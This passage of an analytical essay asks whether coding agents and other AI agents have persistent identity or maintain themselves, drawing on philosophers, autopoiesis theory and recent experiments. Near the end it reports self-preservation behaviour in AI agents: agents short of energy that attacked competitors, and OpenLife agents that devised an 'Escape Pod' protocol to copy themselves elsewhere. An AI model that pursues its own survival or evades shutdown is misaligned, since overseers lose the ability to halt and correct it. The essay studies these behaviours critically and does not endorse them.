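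One reply to Parfit is that other people often need a single answer. Suppose Monday's agent promised a customer a €30 refund, noted it down, and was then copied. Both copies inherit the note and stand in Relation R to that agent, but the shop owes the money only once. Parfit's argument is about a person's concern for their own future, whereas a company needs to know which copy may use a password and which made a bad commit. A shared account, or an owner with the final say as in OurArk, can settle this by rule. Parfit could accept such a rule as a convention, like an agreement about which state inherits a treaty when a country splits.

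### Birch's doctors

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that Relation R doesn't hold even within one chatbot conversation. In a 2025 paper that Keeling and Street quote at length, he calls the feeling of talking to one lasting companion an illusion. Each reply is processed separately, perhaps one in a Vancouver data centre and the next in Virginia, and only the text of the conversation connects them.

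Birch compares this to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. Even if the doctors pass on full transcripts, the next doctor isn't the same person as the last. He adds that the text leaves much of the model's internal state undetermined, so any beliefs a model reconstructs from it would probably differ from the earlier ones.

Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of one model have the same weights and therefore, unlike two doctors, the same tendencies when they receive the same text. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, including memories, it would be natural to say that the first doctor's psychology continued in the second. Keeling and Street concede that this argument doesn't cover services that send some messages to a different model.

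The argument works for successive calls within a session, where the harness passes on the whole text. It is weaker between sessions, when a page of notes replaces a conversation of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The agent is then more like a doctor who has forgotten the patient and reads their own notes on the case. The doctor's training and habits are the same, and probably the blind spots too, but most of what they thought at the last appointment is gone. After a change of model, the situation is very close to the one in Birch's clinic.

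Keeling and Street also reply more broadly that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. When two people play *Dungeons & Dragons*, a queen and a bard can have stable personalities that belong to the shared game and not to either player's brain alone. In the same way, a user and a model create a chatbot's character together, each predicting what the other will do, so the character can survive a change of hardware or even of model. Keeling and Street consider the character real because we can predict the conversation far better by attributing beliefs and aims to it than by trying to follow the underlying computation.

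The shared game is a poor description of a coding agent that works alone for hours with only test results as feedback. But the point about prediction still applies, because a colleague can predict the agent's next edit much more easily from its plan than from its weights.

### Chalmers's threads

David Chalmers agrees with Birch that people aren't talking to any single machine, but in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* he argues that they are interacting with a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the four candidates Chalmers considers for this quasi-agent: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, or a thread. A thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent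 is a virtual entity tied to such a thread.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Machines around the world may help run it, but the customer still adds items to one cart, and nobody calls the cart an illusion.

Congdon thinks the search for a physical location is fruitless, and that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. For coding agents, a more pressing question is where a thread ends. If a thread consists only of the conversation, every restart creates a new agent. If notes can continue the thread, the agent survives a restart and perhaps a change of model. Two sessions with the same notes are then branches of one thread.

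The harness also determines how many threads there are. When Anthropic's engineers dropped context resets, work that had taken several conversations could fit into one. If each conversation is a separate agent, this change to the harness reduced the number of agents on a project. Chalmers could accept this, since a website's designers also decide how long a shopping cart lasts.

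## Whether these loops amount to self-maintenance

Critics who start from biology accept that software can correct errors but deny that this amounts to self-maintenance. A cell builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it dies if it stops. An agent's boundary is different because an engineer can decide where one agent ends and the next begins. To these critics, that difference matters more than how much an agent remembers or how many bugs it fixes.

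### How a cell keeps itself going

Three researchers from Chile, Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, set out the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, in a 1974 paper. An autopoietic system produces the parts that produce it. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how this works in a free-living cell:

1. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules.
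2. These molecules fold and join up into enzymes and membranes, which happens correctly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right chemistry.
3. Proteins in the membrane let nutrients in and waste out, which keeps the chemistry right and lets metabolism continue.

Each step depends on the others. If the transport proteins fail, the fluid changes, new proteins fold badly, and the cell soon lacks the enzymes it needs to make replacements.

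Later theorists described this circle in terms of constraints. A constraint limits what a process can do, as an enzyme does when it steers a chemical reaction towards one product. In the account that Jaeger takes from Montévil and Mossio (2015), a system has closure of constraints if each constraint depends on at least one of the others and helps to produce at least one of the others. With an arrow for "helps to produce", a simplified version for the cell is:

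enzymes → membrane → stable internal chemistry → enzymes

A candle flame keeps itself going for a while too, because its heat melts the wax it burns. But the flame doesn't make its wick, so it lacks closure. A system with closure can still depend on its surroundings, as a cell does for a constant supply of energy and materials.

The third idea is precariousness. A precarious system falls apart unless it acts, so some things are good or bad for it regardless of what anyone thinks. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it needs sugar to stay alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas called this condition "needful freedom", meaning that a living thing can choose some of what it does but must keep acting to survive.

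### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, argues that AI "agents" aren't agents and proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry".

The first difference is that organisms make themselves and so have a goal of their own, to stay alive. An algorithm's goals always come from outside, however indirectly. The second is that computers separate software from hardware as cleanly as possible. No program makes the processor that runs it, whereas a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them. The third is that organisms live in a "large world" of vague and misleading information, while an algorithm has only a "small world" of well-defined problems.

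The third reason has become less convincing as a claim about performance. Programmers often give coding agents vague requests, and the planner in Anthropic's three-agent harness turned a short request into a full specification. The first two reasons don't depend on what the software can do, so improvements in models don't affect them.

Jaeger also distinguishes closure from ordinary feedback. A thermostat controls a heater by feedback, but neither makes the other. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate autopoiesis, and researchers have written programs whose operations redefine the program's own rules. But he doubts that any such simulation could capture everything a living thing can do.

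His most direct argument is that people can save an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works, and that it spends no energy on persisting. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth similarly argues that a computation stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years pass between two steps, whereas a living system has to resist decay continuously. Seth uses this to argue against conscious AI, which is a separate question, but the description fits coding agents well. An agent that waits all weekend for a programmer's answer continues on Monday from exactly the same text.

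### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, ask whether a language model such as ChatGPT is an autonomous agent, and set three conditions:

- **Individuality**: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity**: what counts as success or failure comes from what the system needs in order to continue.
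- **Interactional asymmetry**: the system is the source of its actions and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to meet those needs.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. The third is needed to exclude cases like a nurse changing a patient's drip, which is good for the patient by the patient's own standards but isn't something the patient did.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and part of the third. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a library that can hold a conversation.

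They don't require metabolism, though. They think a person's habits can also form a network that sustains itself, because acting on a habit strengthens it and keeps the person's way of life going. By that standard, software might also maintain itself. An agent's notes affect what it does, which in turn affects its later notes. In Codex, a note that no session uses may disappear, much as an unused habit fades.

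The comparison between an agent's notes and a person's habits is weak on precariousness, because the agent depends less on its notes to keep going. A person who lost every habit would hardly be the same person and might not survive without care, whereas a coding agent that loses all its notes works less efficiently, but the harness still starts its next session. OpenAI, rather than the agent, also chose the rule by which Codex forgets.

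### What files and tests change

Both papers are mainly about language models, and several of their premises don't apply to a model with a harness, files and tests. The first three premises below come from Barandiaran and Almendros, the fourth and seventh from Jaeger, and the fifth and sixth from both.

| Premise | For a model alone | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps no trace of what it has processed | True | False, because files, commits and notes remain |
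| It doesn't recognize a mistake unless someone asks | Less true of models that reason before answering | Often false, since a failed test can reveal the mistake, though silent errors remain |
| It only reacts to prompts | True | Partly true: test results and plans drive most steps, but a person or a timer starts the session |
| Its instructions and computing environment stay fixed | True | Partly true: some agents rewrite their harness, but not the benchmark that judges it |
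| Its goals come from outside | True | True |
| It doesn't produce what it consists of | True | True of the weights and the machines, false of some tools and notes |
| Storage doesn't harm it | True | True, though its notes can go out of date while the project changes |

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions to pursue his goals. They grant that memory, planning, self-review and tools let a model escape some of its passivity, because its output can change what it will react to next. But they deny that this makes it an agent, because none of these additions gives it an existence to maintain.

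Later critics of agents with memory say much the same. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that adding more stored text doesn't produce a persistent identity, and compares this to rereading a diary every few seconds. It also says that such systems don't monitor themselves before they act. That criticism is too broad for coding agents, since a harness can require checks before any work counts as finished, and Helwig's memory software also checks itself.

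*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes an agent's persona as a setting people can adjust, not a commitment the agent upholds. This seems right for persona files, since an agent with a different SOUL.md just writes in a different style, whereas a cell repairs a damaged membrane.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a failure more directly related to survival, in which one of the tested agents would keep allocating memory indefinitely without recognizing the threat to its own operation. Engineers could supply the missing information by showing the agent its memory use, just as they show it test results, but the agent would then be monitoring its memory because someone had told it to.

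### The three loops side by side

The table applies the critics' criteria to the three loops, with a bacterium for comparison.

| Loop | What it detects | What it corrects | Who set the target | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loop | Failed tests and error messages | The program | The user, through the request and often the tests | Bugs remain in the program, and the agent is unaffected |
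| Upkeep loop | Users' corrections, failed commands, benchmark scores | Notes, tools and harness | Users, developers and benchmark designers | Notes and tools go out of date, and later sessions work less well |
| Survival loop, coding agent | Broken machines, unpaid bills, falling demand; staff and other software detect these | Hardware, power supply and restarts; again, others do the work | The provider and its customers | The service ends, but the weights and files last wherever someone keeps a copy |
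| Survival loop, bacterium | Sugar and poisons | Its direction and its own parts | Nobody; the target follows from what keeps it alive | It dies and breaks down |

The task loop gives real feedback and often works, but it doesn't track the agent's own condition. The online shop's agent could fail every test for a month without being harmed.

The difference is clearest when activity stops. If the shop closes for a year and nobody opens the repository, the next session starts from the same commit. The code may no longer work with the payment company's systems, which have changed, but nothing inside the repository has decayed. A bacterium that stopped all activity at room temperature would soon be impossible to revive.

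The repository is still subject to physical decay. As Seth points out, computers use a lot of energy to make sure that every 1 stays a 1 and every 0 stays a 0. Disks also fail, and technicians replace them. The agent benefits from this upkeep, but its own actions play no part in it.

The upkeep loop comes closest to what the critics ask for, particularly in agents such as SICA, whose improved tools help write the next version of the harness. This is a small circle of constraints in software, but the model and the computer, which do most of the agent's work, are outside it.

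### Organisms need supplies too

A defender can reply that no organism survives alone either. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel develops this reply in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025) with an imaginary solar-powered robot that walks towards light when its charge is low. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible, and then installs it. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives. It also monitors its plastic shell for cracks.

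Schwitzgebel argues that such a robot is minimally autopoietic and that engineers could build it with standard methods. People also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies can't make, and sometimes order them online.

The thought experiment does show that needing supplies doesn't by itself disqualify a system. Jaeger would agree, since closure requires a constant flow of energy and materials. But the robot, which might meet the criteria, finds its own faults, chooses the parts and installs them. In a data centre, technicians and monitoring software do all of this for the machines that run a coding agent, so the agent isn't the kind of machine the thought experiment describes.

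Schwitzgebel goes further and suggests that even a desktop computer might qualify as autopoietic, because it updates its drivers, repels viruses and indirectly gets its owner to install new parts. That standard seems too loose, since a car with a low-oil warning light would partly meet it.

A better version of the indirect argument is that customers pay for the useful work coding agents do, and the payments buy the electricity that keeps the agents running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process can last because an institution depends on it, even if the process has no desire for self-preservation.

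Customers pay for coding agents that work well, and that revenue helps keep the agents in service. This loop matters a great deal in practice, but it depends on the decisions of customers and the provider. A session usually has no information about the provider's revenue, and nothing it does in response to a failed test is aimed at that revenue. Similarly, a popular hammer design stays in production because carpenters keep buying it, not because the hammer does anything to maintain itself.

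### Seeds and frozen embryos

Jaeger's point about storage faces a stronger objection. A dry seed can lie in a drawer for years with almost no metabolism, then sprout when watered. Clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen, where their metabolism effectively stops, and thaw them years later. If an embryo is alive while frozen, then being able to store and restart a system doesn't prove that it isn't alive.

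The critics can fall back on a more defensible claim about what happens after the restart. A sprouting seed uses its reserves to grow first a root and then leaves, and it has to reach water and light before those reserves run out. A restarted coding agent reads its progress file and works on the order history page, and the harness can start it again tomorrow even if it does that work badly.

So the possibility of a pause doesn't settle the question, and Jaeger's argument about storage should carry less weight than his argument about closure. Seth's point about time should also carry less weight, at least as a test of whether something maintains itself. Schwitzgebel similarly objects to the demand for continuous renewal, since he sees no reason why replacing parts only when necessary shouldn't count.

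### A matter of degree

Perhaps self-maintenance comes in degrees. If so, a coding agent that repairs its notes and tools maintains itself a little, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does so a little more, and a bacterium does so far more than either.

Symons and Abumusab propose studying agency in dimensions and degrees, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, prefer a threshold, because people trust an agent with things that they wouldn't leave to a machine that merely resembles one. In their model, a system, living or not, is an agent if it meets two conditions. Its actions and goals must always depend on three factors: its environment, its repertoire of possible actions, and its "accessible history", meaning what that individual system has learned and achieved. These factors must also change with what the system does.

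By this test, the language models of 2024 weren't yet agents, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought they might become agents if given memory and specialized tools. A coding agent with six months of its own notes has much of what they describe. It is harder to say whether it forms goals, since most of its goals are steps towards something a user asked for. Their account is useful mainly because it separates agency from self-maintenance, which the critics combine. A system could qualify as an agent because of its history and still do nothing to keep itself in existence.

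Degrees also need a scale. Money offers a simple one for software that pays its own way:

s = what the system earns / what it costs to run

A system with s = 1 covers its costs. A vending machine can have an s well above 1, but nobody thinks it maintains itself, so the system must also detect when it is running short and change what it does in response. A scale that included all of these criteria would be more informative than a yes or no. It would still put today's ordinary coding agents close to zero on survival, because they neither receive the income nor track the cost.

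### Feedback without survival

Engineers can fairly reply that control theory requires none of this. A control system measures its distance from a target and acts to reduce it. A coding agent with tests does the same, so by this definition it is false that coding agents lack feedback loops.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Rafiee and the reinforcement learning pioneer Sutton explain why critics aren't satisfied. They distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard of success comes from the system. A control system evaluates itself at every moment, and a reinforcement learner can judge a whole series of actions by its results, but people supply the standard in both cases.

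Rafiee and Sutton hold that language models can't evaluate their output without an outside signal. A coding agent needs that signal, but it can decide to run the tests and can write new ones, so the answer to the first question is at least partly yes. The answer to the second is still no, because the agent doesn't set the standard its tests have to meet. When the shop's agent misread the €50 rule and wrote a test to match, the test was wrong because it conflicted with what the shop wanted.

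A bacterium that keeps swimming away from food dies, but nothing comparable happens to an agent whose test fails. A defender might answer that the bacterium didn't choose its standard either, since evolution produced it, but the standard's origin doesn't change what happens to a bacterium that fails to meet it.

Rafiee and Sutton end with the open question of what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. They mention battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates. The upkeep loop would count as self-maintenance only if the definition included learned competence.

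### Giving agents something to lose

Several researchers have tried to build the missing loop by making agents use energy to stay active. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation, every token uses up some of an agent's energy, and larger models use more per token. Agents earn energy by solving problems. An agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates energy to revive it, so its "death" is more like the storage of an embryo. The agents' instructions name survival as their main motivation, so this target also comes from outside the agents.

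*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested agents without instructing them to survive. The agents moved around a grid, using two units of energy for each move and one for standing still, and the simulation removed any agent that reached zero. When energy was scarce, some agents put self-preservation ahead of their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. This is evidence that agents can act to preserve themselves without being told to, though the behaviour may still come from the models' training text, which has many descriptions of people and animals trying to stay alive.

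In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) put a tiny neural network of 416 weights on a public test blockchain, a shared record that many computers check. An extension of the system charges the network a "metabolic" cost each cycle, and the network may continue only while its balance is above zero. The network itself ran for 2.36 days, and its host computer had to resume it twice in that time. Suzuki says the cost represents only the consumption side of a metabolism, and acknowledges that an operator can still halt the network.

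### OpenLife

The most ambitious attempt, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), put six agents on the open internet with memory, tools, online accounts and a way to receive payments, but no assigned task. The paper covers about twelve weeks of the experiment, up to mid-June 2026. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, inside a modified version of OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email.

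OpenLife has an elaborate upkeep loop. Background processes organized an agent's memories, evaluated the results of its actions and proposed changes to its policy and persona files. Another process built missing skills or asked a person for help. A budget was supposed to add a survival loop. Each call to a model reduced the budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

Early on, the harness woke an agent called sami every five minutes, dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time. Most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. An agent that can reduce its own spending when money is short has a small part of a survival loop.

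The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that sami had compiled and published. This was the first income any of the agents had earned on its own. Measured against the starting balance and the allowance up to then, s was below 1%.

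Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents weren't good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and websites blocked them with phone verification and tests meant to exclude machines. The experiment can't separate these causes, since even a capable person would struggle to earn a living online without a phone number or a bank account.

The researchers noticed that a model that competently solves problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it persist. This observation supports the critics, who say such systems can't choose what matters for their own survival. However, it is an impression from one project, and the researchers treat the weakness as an engineering problem.

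A change to the agents' instructions makes their behaviour harder to interpret. OpenClaw's standard prompt told them not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April the researchers deleted this instruction and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The number of messages agents sent when no one had written in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new wording.

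The same caution applies to what the agents wrote about themselves. After the book sale, sami said that writing and surviving had "connected for the first time". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) found that talk of mortality and lost memory is a predictable result of persona files such as SOUL.md. Such statements are partly accurate about the software, but they aren't evidence that the agent has a stake in its survival.

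People also did much of the work, including opening accounts, repairing failures and making changes that the agents requested, and they could halt any agent. The agents devised an "Escape Pod" protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the others had agreed that its host computer was dead. If the protocol worked without human help, it would be the clearest survival loop in the project and the most worrying for anyone who needs to shut an agent down. Masumori and colleagues describe the agents' support systems as incomplete. They had seen no attempts to bypass containment, but they don't claim this guarantees safety.

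The OpenLife paper claims neither closure nor autopoiesis for its system. It describes Claude Code and Codex as sophisticated automation rather than autonomy, because people define the tasks and judge the results. The builders of artificial life and the critics therefore agree about ordinary coding agents, but they disagree about whether automation differs from autonomy only in degree.

### What would change each side's mind

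The first disagreement is over what a system has to produce. Jaeger thinks that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. Schwitzgebel replies that autopoiesis is about how parts relate to one another, and quotes Maturana and Varela as saying that a system's organization doesn't specify what its components are like. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, similarly doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living systems.

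A working version of Schwitzgebel's robot would be strong evidence here. If it ran for years and found and replaced its own failing parts, Jaeger could still object that the parts came from a factory, but he would then have to explain why buying a leg differs in principle from eating an amino acid. Seth's position could accommodate such a robot, since his article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* concludes that conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If repeated attempts to build the robot failed because its parts wore out faster than it could diagnose and replace them, defenders of the idea would have to explain why cells can replace their parts in time.

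The sides also disagree about where the target comes from, which an experiment could test with fewer resources. Researchers could give some of OpenLife's agents a real budget but no mention of life or survival, and give others the "artificial life" wording and unlimited money. If only the wording changed the agents' behaviour, Barandiaran and Almendros would have good grounds to say the agents were acting out the prompt. If agents with a real budget learned to protect whatever kept them running, even after researchers changed it without telling them, the critics would have to explain why this target still came from outside.

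Researchers could address the remaining disagreement, over whether self-maintenance comes in degrees, by withdrawing human help in stages. They could stop the allowance, then the repairs, then the restarts, and record how long the agent lasts at each stage. If that time grew steadily with better models and better memory, it would favour the view that self-maintenance comes in degrees. If every agent failed soon after people withdrew, whatever its model or memory, the critics' threshold would look more like a real boundary.
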